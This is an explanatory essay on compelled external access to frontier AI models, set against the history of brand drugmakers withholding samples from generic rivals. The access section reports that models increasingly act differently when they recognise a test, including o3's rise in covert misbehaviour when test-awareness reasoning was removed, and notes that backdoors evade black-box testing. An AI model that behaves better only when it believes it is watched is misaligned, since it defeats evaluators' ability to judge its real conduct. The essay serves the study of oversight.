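# Should frontier AI developers be compelled to give rivals and independent evaluators access to their models?

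## Who wants access to frontier models, and what kinds of access there are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that makes it, called a frontier developer, usually decides which outsiders may test it for dangerous abilities, how closely they may look, how long they have, and what they may publish. A law compelling access would take away some of those decisions by requiring the developer to admit certain testers whether or not it agreed. Whether such a law would be wise, and whether it should help rival developers, independent evaluators or both, are open questions. American drug law has already dealt with a similar problem. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to test it against the original, and some brand manufacturers refused to sell samples to their would-be competitors. In both industries, a single seller controls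 the only supply of the product that others need to test.

### Closed models and safety evaluations

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and examine the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. The public can use these closed models through an app, and programmers can use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send thousands of questions and adjust a few settings. Either way, the developer can log requests, limit their number, filter the answers, replace the model or close the account. Before a model is released, outsiders can use it only if the developer gives them access.

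*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. A safety evaluation examines properties that bear on harm. For example, a team might spend three weeks asking a model, through its API, to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and then report one of the paper's sample conclusions: "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

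The value of an evaluation depends on how thoroughly the team was able to test the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding none may only mean that the testers lacked the right prompts, tools or enough time. Much of the technical case for deeper access rests on this asymmetry. Testing the model also can't show whether managers followed their own release procedure. To check that, an outsider needs documents and interviews.

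### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and time to study it. The paper divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It reveals less than other kinds of access because the developer's architecture and weights stay hidden, although a competitor that collects enough outputs can train a new model on them, which is called distillation. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on their skill. Black-box testing has also proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours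 that only a particular trigger sets off.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. The most easily explained example is the log-probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

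An evaluator who can read a model's log-probabilities can calculate how likely a specific harmful answer is without having to sample it. Suppose the chance is one in ten thousand. A black-box tester who draws a thousand samples will miss the answer about nine times in ten, but if the public sends the same prompt a million times, the answer will appear about a hundred times. Charnock and colleagues also put fine-tuning at this level of access. The evaluator trains the model further on data it chooses, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not. But log-probabilities can also let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and a leaked record of successful fine-tuning attacks would be useful to criminals.

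With white-box access, evaluators can examine the model's weights, its architecture and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can look for internal signs of deception, or alter the activations and watch what changes. Such methods have uncovered dangerous behaviour that prompting missed. They also carry the largest security risk, since a determined evaluator might reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can run these tests without being handed the weights, either through a special API or on the developer's premises.

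Two other kinds of access matter as much as how deeply a tester can see into the model. One is access to a version with its safeguards removed, often called "helpful-only". When a model refuses a task, it may be unable to do it or may only have been trained to decline, and a tester can use this version to find out which. A malicious tester would also want it for planning a cyberattack. The other is access to information about what the training data contained, what the developer filtered out and what its own tests found. Knowing how much hazardous biology went into the training data helps an evaluator decide where to probe, but a competitor who learned how the developer selects its data would have a trade secret. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, suggests that a third party could read such material and publish only its conclusion.

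Researchers do not use the terms for types of access consistently. Charnock and colleagues count a view of the chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) as compatible with black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also have a category called "outside-the-box", which covers helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, training data and company documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of how to investigate AI incidents, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs and settings of a deployed system without any of the model's internals. A statute that promised only "grey-box access" would lead to disputes over what it covered, so a workable right would have to list the specific tools and records.

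Evaluators are asking for deeper access than before because models increasingly behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run with OpenAI, on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers deleted passages about being tested from the model's chain of thought, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment requires editing the reasoning text midway, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. Reading the reasoning text is not enough either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, 0.8% of cases showed awareness of the test in writing, while analysis of the activations suggested unwritten awareness in 6.5%. The second figure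 depends on how accurate that analysis is, and Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends. Still, editing o3's reasoning directly had a large effect on its behaviour, and it is hard to see how a black-box tester could correct for that effect.

### What evaluators usually get

In practice most evaluators get much less than this. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most had only ordinary user access, while a select few had earlier or deeper access. Even the deepest arrangements they knew of, with government institutes and two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, were limited to API testing, some internal documents, views of the chain of thought, helpful-only versions, a single staff interview and private assurances from the company. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a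 closed model, but they relied on public information and warn that actual access may differ from what companies disclose.

Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run the tools they already have but can seldom build new ones or repeat a failed run. Brundage and colleagues also list more mundane problems, including very low request limits, model updates halfway through a test, and providers that substitute a weaker version at busy times without saying so.

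Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including their test questions. If a developer trains its next model on those questions, the test is spoiled, and companies often decline to promise not to do this. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any access arrangement has to protect both sides.

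Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer more access without giving up much, up to a point. They group their categories into three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They judge that the middle level, AL2, is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. It includes fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. They argue that existing contracts and technical controls can handle the remaining risk. That seems plausible for the situation they had in mind, a handful of vetted evaluators on good terms with the developer, but the argument applies less well to an evaluator the developer distrusts.

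Outside evaluators' access to frontier models changed in 2026, though not uniformly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, even though some of the gravest risks may arise months earlier, when the company uses the model internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise reports that most outside evaluations had not reached developers' live internal systems. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Two months later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still described independent evaluation as depending on the goodwill of a few companies.

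### Rivals, independent evaluators and governments

A rival developer is in some ways the best-equipped tester, because it has the engineers, the computing power and tests from its own models. But it also stands to gain the most from what it sees, and it benefits if the model does badly.

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that does not compete with it. There is some disagreement over how separate the two must be, since evaluators often depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), states that, at a minimum, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Academics who test released models through ordinary accounts are also independent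 evaluators. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), they risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, and many of them want a safe harbour, a legal promise that good-faith testing will go unpunished. A safe harbour protects people who already have access, but it does not help an evaluator who needs a model before release or a view of its activations.

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that government institutes are in no stronger a position. Over about five weeks, the access of Britain's AI Security Institute depended first on a company's choice and then on another government's decisions. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, but in September *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Later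 that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British could test them. Washington had dropped the request by mid-October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

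### Degrees of obligation

The main reason to compel access is the developer's conflict of interest. A company that wants to release a model also chooses who examines it and on what terms, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a motive to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as a risk built into the arrangement but do not document a case of it.

The main argument against compelled access is that access can reveal sensitive information. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that giving outsiders access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. A developer that chooses its testers can refuse those it does not trust, and compulsion would limit that power.

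Legislators have at least three options for regulating access. They can impose no obligation, which leaves the developer free to admit whom it likes. They can require the developer to admit *some* evaluator but let it choose which one. The European code calls for developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, makes large frontier developers hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its requirements. The most demanding option is to require the developer to admit *any* qualified requester, which is close to what Congress eventually did for generic drugmakers.

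A developer that only has to admit one evaluator of its choice can lawfully drop a critical tester and hire a more lenient one with the right credentials, and the rejected tester has no claim. A duty to admit any qualified requester would give a qualified tester a claim, but someone other than the developer would then have to decide who qualifies, what they may see, who pays and how quickly a refusal can be challenged. A statute could also treat requesters differently, giving non-profit evaluators an enforceable right and government institutes a broader one, while leaving rivals to bargain for access.

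## Brand drugmakers that withheld samples from generic rivals

Generic drugmakers need their competitors' products for a test that the US Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 requires. The act lets a company apply to sell a copy of an approved drug without repeating the animal and clinical studies behind the original. In an abbreviated new drug application, the generic maker must instead show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the brand drug, and is bioequivalent to it. The FDA considers two drugs bioequivalent if the body absorbs them at rates and to extents that do not differ significantly when the dose and conditions are alike (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Forces influencing generic drug development in the United States*). For an ordinary tablet, researchers usually give both products to volunteers and measure how much of the drug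 reaches the blood and how fast.

This testing usually takes 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug, according to the FDA's May 2018 *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*. Generic companies pay for the units, normally ordering them from a wholesaler at the market price. Congress had already provided that such testing does not infringe a patent. But the law did not require the brand company to supply the drug, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) points out.

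Brand companies had a strong motive to refuse. In *Antitrust Concerns and the FDA Approval Process*, Meier (2017) testified to a House subcommittee for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, that the first generic typically sells for 20% to 30% less than the brand drug and that later entrants push the discount to 85% or more. State laws then let pharmacists substitute the cheaper version. A patent delays generic competition for a fixed number of years, but a company that controls every source of its drug could, in principle, delay it indefinitely by withholding samples.

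### How companies closed off the supply

Most drugs in the United States move through open distribution, in which large wholesalers sell to pharmacies and hospitals without restriction. Under closed distribution, the manufacturer decides who may buy. The *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (2023) explains that closed distribution reduces sales, so companies normally use it only for drugs that are dangerous or hard to store or administer.

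Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a life-threatening infection, and had been in open distribution since the 1950s. Vyera Pharmaceuticals, then called Turing, bought the rights in 2015 and raised the price from $17.60 to $750 a tablet. The drug had no patent protection, so a price like that would ordinarily have attracted generic makers quickly. According to *Federal Court Imposes Penalties on Former CEO and Large Shareholder*, the law firm Gibson Dunn's account of the case that followed, Vyera took several steps to keep them out. It restricted the types of customer its distributors could supply, capped the number of bottles one customer could buy at a time, and bought back stock that wholesalers already held. It also watched distributors' sales reports for signs that bottles were reaching generic companies. The FTC (2020) alleged in its complaint that Vyera's contracts also barred distributors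 and purchasers from reselling the drug to generic companies or their agents.

Generic makers met such contracts elsewhere too. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Examining the Impact of Voluntary Restricted Distribution Systems* (2017) contains an account by Bruce Leicher, the general counsel of Momenta Pharmaceuticals, who spoke for the generic industry at a hearing in March 2017. He said wholesalers had begun to ask Momenta whether it wanted a drug for generic studies. When it said yes, some replied that their contracts forbade the sale. They did not refuse when Momenta wanted the same product for research on a new drug, even though far less was known about the new drug's safety.

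Other brand companies said that safety rules prevented them from selling. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a drug with serious risks. A REMS may consist only of a leaflet for patients, but the strictest contain "elements to assure safe use", which can require special certification for doctors and pharmacies, or regular tests for patients. A generic manufacturer is not a certified pharmacy, so a wholesaler that sold to it could breach the programme. Brand companies argued that they might also breach it by selling to the manufacturer directly. The 2007 statute barred companies from using these elements to "block or delay approval" of a generic, but it did not give the FDA the power to order a sale.

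### The scale of the problem

In May 2018 the FDA published a list of drugs that generic companies said they could not get. It had received 164 inquiries about 52 drugs, according to Generics Bulletin's *REMS Abuse Website*. Mezher (2018), in *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling Generic Competitors*, reported that 31 of the inquiries were about Celgene's drugs, 26 about Actelion's, and 11 each about Gilead's and Novartis's. Celgene and Actelion had already fought generic makers in court over access to samples.

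Many of the listed drugs had no safety programme that could explain a refusal. BioPharma Dive found that 27 of the 52 drugs, including all four of Novartis's, had no REMS with elements to assure safe use. When the FDA updated the list in February 2019, 29 of the 54 drugs had no REMS limits on their distribution. A company might still have had another reason to restrict these drugs, such as storage.

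The figures are counts of complaints that the FDA had not investigated or confirmed, as the law firm AGG's *Say My Name, Say My Name* stressed at the time. Some of the companies named may have eventually supplied samples, and some generic makers wrote to the FDA before asking the brand company because they expected trouble. The list could also miss cases. Momenta sometimes dropped a project when a wholesaler refused, without approaching the manufacturer, and the FDA left out inquiries from companies developing copies of biological medicines. It's therefore hard to say whether 52 is too high or too low.

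Estimates of the cost are weaker still. A widely cited figure of $5.4 billion a year in lost savings comes from a 2014 study that the generic industry's trade association commissioned. Worthy (2016), in *Don't sell out safety*, an article from an advocacy group that opposed forcing brand companies to sell, points out that the study covered 40 unnamed drugs picked by the association's members. Only 16 of them had a REMS, and four drugs made up more than half of the sales. The study also assumed that the FDA would approve a generic version of every drug. These are serious objections to the figure, but they do not show that withholding samples was rare or harmless.

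### The safety argument and the reply

Thalidomide is the best example for the brand companies' case. Around 1960 it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Celgene later sold it in the United States as Thalomid, a treatment for other diseases, at first under a programme of education and controlled prescribing that predated the REMS law. Even a few diverted tablets could do severe harm. Worthy argues that a forced sale could give dangerous drugs to companies without proper safeguards, and that stolen samples could reach the black market.

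Brand companies also worried about legal and regulatory risks to themselves. A manufacturer that breached its REMS faced penalties of between $250,000 and $10 million. If a generic maker's test injured someone, the brand company might be sued, and the FDA might tighten the restrictions on the original drug or withdraw it. Worthy relies on court decisions that held brand companies liable for injuries from generic copies, but acknowledges that a growing number of courts were refusing to hold them liable.

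Generic makers replied that the FDA regulated them too and could check their precautions. According to Meier, the FDA had found the generic company Mylan's testing protocols sufficient for thalidomide, sold as Thalomid, and for Revlimid, a related cancer drug, but Mylan alleged that Celgene still kept it from getting samples. David Mitchell, a patient who had taken Revlimid for more than five years, told the 2017 hearing that his part in its safety programme took five to ten minutes and consisted of a nurse reading out warnings and an automated telephone survey. He said any generic manufacturer could have copied it. His account may understate the work behind such a programme, but it suggests that a competent rival could have provided the same safeguards.

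The safety argument seems strongest before anyone independent has examined the buyer's plans. Once the FDA had approved those plans, the remaining worries were mostly about lawsuits and reputation, which a contract or a statute could address. The argument never applied to drugs such as Daraprim. Worthy herself wrote that Turing's restrictions on it had no medical justification and served only to keep competitors away. It is similarly hard to judge why AI developers refuse access on security grounds, because either a real danger or a commercial motive can lead them to do so.

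### Letters and a public list

The FDA tried to address the safety objection by writing to the brand companies. Under draft guidance from December 2014, a generic maker could send the agency its plan for the bioequivalence test. FDA staff compared the precautions in the plan with those in the brand drug's REMS. If they were comparable, the FDA could tell the brand company, in a safety determination letter, that selling samples to the generic maker would not violate the REMS.

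To request a letter, a generic maker had to sign a form allowing the FDA to tell the brand company who it was and which drug it meant to copy, and accepting that other confidential information might be disclosed too. Some companies declined to sign. Between 2016 and 2018 the FDA received 22 requests and issued 12 letters. Brand companies generally did not tell the agency whether they had then supplied the drug. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told the 2017 hearing that the agency had no authority to make them supply it. The FDA sent no such letters for drugs without a REMS, because there was no restriction to clarify.

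The best evidence on how the letters worked is *Generic Drug Development* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Between March 2018 and October 2019, GAO staff analysed FDA data, spoke to officials at the FDA and the FTC, and interviewed four generic and five brand companies. They chose the generic companies based on whether they had made at least six inquiries to the FDA about samples, whether they had negotiated a shared safety programme, and what conditions their drugs treated. All five brand companies made drugs that these four had complained about. GAO therefore heard both sides of some disputes, but interviews with nine companies chosen this way cannot show how common a view was across the industry.

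Their answers on the letters were as follows.

| | Generic companies (4) | Brand companies (5) |
|---|---|---|
| View of the letters | Three said they were not useful, because they did not require anyone to supply samples | Three said they addressed their safety concerns |
| View of access to samples | All four said that lack of access to drugs with restrictive REMS had delayed or discouraged development | Two said they knew of no specific case in which a generic company had difficulty or had asked for such samples |

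The two views of the letters are compatible. A letter could reassure a company that was willing to sell but afraid of breaking the rules, but it couldn't make a company sell if it preferred not to have a competitor. The letters may even have added a step. Two of the brand companies told GAO that they now asked generic makers to obtain one before they would provide samples, and a group representing generic companies complained that the letter had become another requirement.

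Even a brand drugmaker that agreed to sell samples could be slow to deliver them. In June 2016 a representative of Amneal, a generic manufacturer, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had asked for samples of a REMS drug in December 2013. Amneal had signed a supply agreement four months before the hearing but still had no samples.

The FDA's other remedy was the list of names. Gottlieb hoped that publishing it would reduce the obstacles to getting samples, but Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told Mezher that publicity might not be enough and that the practice might have to be made illegal. GAO's interviews, held only months after the list appeared, gave his view some support. One of the four generic companies called the list helpful but had not noticed much change in its access to samples. Another thought it was too early to judge. Two brand companies said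 they did not know of any requests, and one objected that it had since sold the drug in question. After Congress gave generic makers a right to samples in the CREATES Act of December 2019, the FDA took the list down, saying it had served its purpose.

### Delay over shared safety programmes

A generic maker that obtained samples could still face a second obstacle. If the brand drug had a REMS with elements to assure safe use, the law normally required both companies to share a single programme, so that doctors and pharmacies would have to register only once. The FDA would not approve the generic until the companies agreed on the programme or the agency waived the requirement.

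The procedure began with a notice from the FDA to the generic maker, which then had to contact the brand company. The FDA held an opening meeting, and the companies could form a working group that reported to the agency every two weeks. They had to settle how to split the costs, who would be liable, how to protect confidential information and whether the generic maker needed a licence for any patented part of the programme. The brand company had no commercial reason to hurry, because it kept the market as long as the talks continued.

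Deliberate delay was hard to distinguish from ordinary negotiation. One generic company told GAO that brand companies would not meet it at all, and another said its talks had lasted almost two years. Of the four brand companies with experience of such talks, three described them as difficult and complex. That may well be true, since the talks covered many issues and the parties were sometimes suing each other over patents. Deliberate delay is harder to establish than a refusal to sell, which happens on a definite date, because a slow negotiation can have an innocent explanation at every stage.

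A waiver let the generic maker set up a separate programme with the same safeguards. The FDA treated this as a last resort. Between 2007 and GAO's analysis, it received 13 requests and granted three, the first in 2013, though some of the others were still awaiting a decision on the drug itself. Generic versions of Lotronex, a drug for gastrointestinal conditions, reached the market this way after talks with the brand company failed. Two companies told GAO that their waivers had taken almost a year. Pharmacists' groups warned that every additional programme meant more work for the people dispensing the drugs.

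The FDA decided that all versions of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence, should share one programme, but the generic makers and the brand manufacturer, Reckitt Benckiser, could not agree on it, and the dispute went to court. In 2014 a federal district court dismissed the claim that Reckitt Benckiser had a duty to cooperate on the programme, partly because the generic makers could ask the FDA for a waiver. It let other antitrust claims against the company proceed. The court also thought that refusing to supply samples was different and could violate antitrust law.

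## Antitrust suits over withheld drug samples

Until the end of 2019, a generic maker that could not buy samples had little choice but to sue under antitrust law. An early version of the 2007 bill that created the REMS system would have required brand companies to sell generic makers enough of a restricted drug for testing, but the final version left this out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (2019). Antitrust law was an awkward substitute because it punishes companies that keep a monopoly by unfair means but seldom counts a failure to help a competitor as unfair.

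### The right to refuse and its exceptions

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids monopolisation. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant has monopoly power in a properly defined market and that it gained or kept that power deliberately, through anticompetitive conduct rather than a better product, business skill or luck. The parties in the sample cases mostly disputed conduct, where the brand companies had an initial advantage because the Supreme Court had recognised a private manufacturer's right to choose whom it deals with in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). A refusal to deal, meaning a decision not to sell to or cooperate with a rival, is therefore lawful unless it falls within an exception.

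The best-known exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the retail price. The Supreme Court held it liable, mainly because it had given up profitable sales for no normal business reason. The reasoning is that a refusal that loses money today makes sense only if the company expects to earn it back later from weaker competition. So a plaintiff who relies on *Aspen Skiing* has to show that the defendant sacrificed short-term profit without a legitimate reason.

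Withheld samples seem to fit this well, because the brand company turns down a generic maker's offer to buy a few thousand tablets at the market price.

Nineteen years later the Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, a local telephone company, to open its network to competitors, and the suit alleged that Verizon had done this poorly. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2. The ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, so its decision was some evidence of its motives. Verizon had dealt with its rivals only because a statute required it to, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building things worth sharing and would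 leave judges to set prices and terms.

*Trinko* did not settle whether a plaintiff must prove that it had dealt with the defendant before, or whether earlier dealings are only one kind of evidence of a bad motive. Brand companies had rarely sold anything to generic makers, so if past dealing was required, most sample cases would fail at the start.

Generic makers found some help in an older decision, *Otter Tail Power* (1973), which *Trinko* discussed without overruling. In *Otter Tail*, an electricity company carried power over its lines for some customers but refused to do so for others. The Court imposed a duty to deal even though the company had never dealt with those it refused. A brand company that sells to hospitals but not to generic makers seems to be in a similar position.

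The last route was the essential-facilities doctrine, which concerns something that competitors can't do without. The usual statement of the test comes from a federal appeals court's decision in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). The plaintiff must show that:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist has denied the competitor its use; and
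4. the monopolist could feasibly have provided it.

On its face, the essential facilities doctrine is the easiest test for a generic maker to meet, because it requires neither past dealing nor a sacrifice of profit. The generic maker needs the brand drug itself, since the FDA requires a comparison with that exact product. But the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognised the doctrine, and that there was no need for it where a regulator could compel access. The point about regulators has little force for drug samples, because the FDA had no such power. Still, the Court's lack of recognition made judges cautious, and none of the rulings described below was decided on the basis of the doctrine.

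### Actelion v. Apotex

In the first of the two main cases, the brand company sued first. Actelion sold Tracleer, which treats a rare and life-threatening form of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Starting in June 2010, several generic makers asked for samples, offering to pay the market price and follow the limits in the drug's REMS, but Actelion refused. According to FDA Law Blog's *Actelion Seeks Judgment on the Pleadings in Lawsuit Over Restricted Distribution* (2013), two of the generic makers, Apotex and Roxane, threatened to sue and to notify the FTC, and in September 2012 Actelion asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that it had no duty to supply them. Apotex and Roxane responded with antitrust counterclaims, and a third generic maker, Actavis, joined them.

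Actelion claimed a "right to choose with whom it does business" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *FTC Chimes In On Restricted Distribution and Generic Competition*) and asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims before anyone gathered evidence. The generic makers answered that Actelion was abusing a monopoly.

In March 2013 the FTC filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. The FTC said that brand companies may improperly use restricted distribution to impede generic competition, and asked the court to weigh the unusual way the law regulates drugs and the possible consequences for patients and others who pay for them. Regulation mattered because a generic maker that can't buy the brand drug can't apply for approval of its own version, whereas in most industries a company can launch a product without buying its rival's.

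Judge Noel Hillman refused to end the case early. His reasons survive mainly as quoted by another judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Oral Opinion* (2014). He thought the generic makers might well win if they could prove that Actelion cared less about safety than about using the REMS, exclusive distribution agreements and an "otherwise legitimate refusal to deal" together to extend its monopoly. He also noted that the ski company's refusal to sell at retail had counted in *Aspen Skiing*, along with past dealing. His order of 21 October 2013 sent the case on to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

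The parties then settled, and Actelion agreed to sell Tracleer to some of the generic companies. This was a success, and a fairly quick one for antitrust litigation. Even so, generic versions didn't reach the market until 2019, more than three years after the patent was due to expire in November 2015. Testing and FDA review would have taken some of that time, so the refusal to sell doesn't explain the whole delay.

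### Mylan v. Celgene

Mylan's complaint against Celgene, filed in April 2014, alleges a much longer exchange over Thalomid and Revlimid. A court has to accept such allegations as true when it decides whether a case can proceed.

Mylan first wrote to Celgene about Thalomid in October 2004, through an intermediary. Eight months later Celgene replied that its policy was not to deal with intermediaries, so Mylan wrote directly. Celgene said it would need the FDA's agreement, so Mylan sent the agency its study plans, which the FDA called "acceptable" in September 2007. In January 2008 Celgene replied that it had concerns independent of the FDA's oversight and asked for ten categories of information, including Mylan's record of compliance and its insurance. The companies spent about five months agreeing on confidentiality and another eight on who would pay if a study injured someone. Celgene asked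 for more information during those talks and asked about insurance again in June 2009, and Mylan then gave up on Thalomid.

Mylan's request for Revlimid samples went much the same way. The FDA found Mylan's plans adequate in July 2013. In March 2014 Mylan sent a signed promise to cover Celgene's liability and asked for samples by the 14th. On the 20th Celgene asked for eight more categories of information. Mylan sued two weeks later.

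Celgene argued that a duty to deal arises only if both the two companies have dealt before and the refusal makes no economic sense. It also claimed a patent right to withhold sales, and its patents on the two drugs ran to 2023 and 2027. Mylan admitted that it had no history of dealing with Celgene, but said it needed to show only that the refusal made no economic sense. The FTC filed another amicus brief in June 2014, supporting letting such claims go forward.

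In December 2014, Judge Esther Salas allowed Mylan's claim against Celgene to proceed. She read *Trinko* as treating past dealing as a "proxy" for whether a company would give up profit to hurt competition, which other evidence could also show. She found it enough that Mylan had alleged that Celgene sold the drugs at retail and supplied research organisations while refusing Mylan, with no legitimate reason for the difference. She acknowledged that the federal appeals court in New York had dismissed a claim for lack of past dealing, and that a Pennsylvania court had just done the same in the Suboxone case, though the Pennsylvania court had itself distinguished the cases about samples.

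FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015) reports that Mylan's essential-facilities claim also survived. Judge Salas mentioned the doctrine only in a footnote, though, so the claim's survival is little evidence of how strong it was.

She did dismiss Mylan's claims about Celgene's contracts with distributors and pharmacies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade, requires that the parties committed themselves to a common anticompetitive scheme, and a signed contract alone does not show that. Mylan had not alleged that the distributors knew of such a scheme or stood to gain from it, and the contracts appeared to be mainly for running the safety programme.

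The case then went on for more than four years. In March 2015 the appeals court declined to step in. In December 2017 Judge Salas indicated that Celgene could probably be liable for its conduct after the FDA accepted Mylan's test plans, but not for its earlier conduct, according to Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation*. In October 2018 she declined to rule for Celgene on the refusals that followed the FDA's approval. Saiber (2018), one of the law firms that represented Mylan, expected a trial in 2019 and said Celgene could face damages of hundreds of millions of dollars.

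Mylan's case against Celgene settled without a trial, almost fifteen years after Mylan's first letter. In July 2019 Mylan disclosed in a securities filing that Celgene would pay it $62 million, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019) reported. Days earlier Celgene had agreed to pay $55 million to settle a related class action. The reports mention no agreement to supply samples.

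### How a safety reason is tested

Judge Salas's dividing line makes sense. Before the FDA reviewed Mylan's plans, Celgene could reasonably worry about what an unknown buyer might do with thalidomide. Once the agency responsible for the drug's safety had found those plans adequate, Celgene needed another reason to withhold samples.

The fullest examination of whether a stated safety reason was genuine came in a second case about Tracleer. The Government Employees Health Association, a non-profit that provides health benefits to federal employees, sued Actelion in November 2018 on behalf of those who had paid for the drug. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeals court revived it. After years of discovery, Actelion asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge grants only if no reasonable jury could side with the other party. The U.S. District Court for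 the District of Maryland denied the request in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

The opinion splits the safety defence into two questions, one of which is whether the REMS prohibited a sale. Its terms let Actelion distribute Tracleer only through certified pharmacies, to enrolled patients who had prescriptions from certified doctors and had taken the required tests. Actelion's expert pointed out that there was no exception for bioequivalence studies. But in 2010 the FDA had published draft guidance on the bioequivalence testing it expected for Tracleer, which would be odd if its own safety programme made that testing impossible. The 2007 statute also barred companies from using such programmes to block generics. The judge thought a jury could decide that question either way.

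The other part is whether Actelion believed its own explanation. Here the evidence came from the company's files and from sworn testimony:

- An internal presentation set a goal of extending exclusivity, and listed "regulatory requirements" among the ways to protect a product after its exclusivity ended.
- Actelion had given Tracleer to academic researchers without making them follow the REMS.
- In May 2013 it told Apotex by email that its right to refuse was "not premised on the existence of the Tracleer REMS".

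The email is striking but may be innocent, since a lawyer might write such a sentence to preserve a second argument without giving up the first. The presentation shows that the company wanted to keep its exclusivity, as most companies do. The academic samples are harder to explain away.

An academic laboratory can lose or misuse tablets as easily as a generic maker can, but the laboratory does not threaten the drug's sales. The comparison is limited because the opinion does not specify how much of the drug the researchers received or what precautions they took.

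Actelion sent Apotex the email when refusing a request for samples. But the presentation was internal, and the evidence about the academic samples came from sworn testimony in 2022. A company that is refused samples sees only what the brand company chooses to tell it, so it usually has to sue, and get far enough to demand documents, to find out whether a safety reason was sincere.

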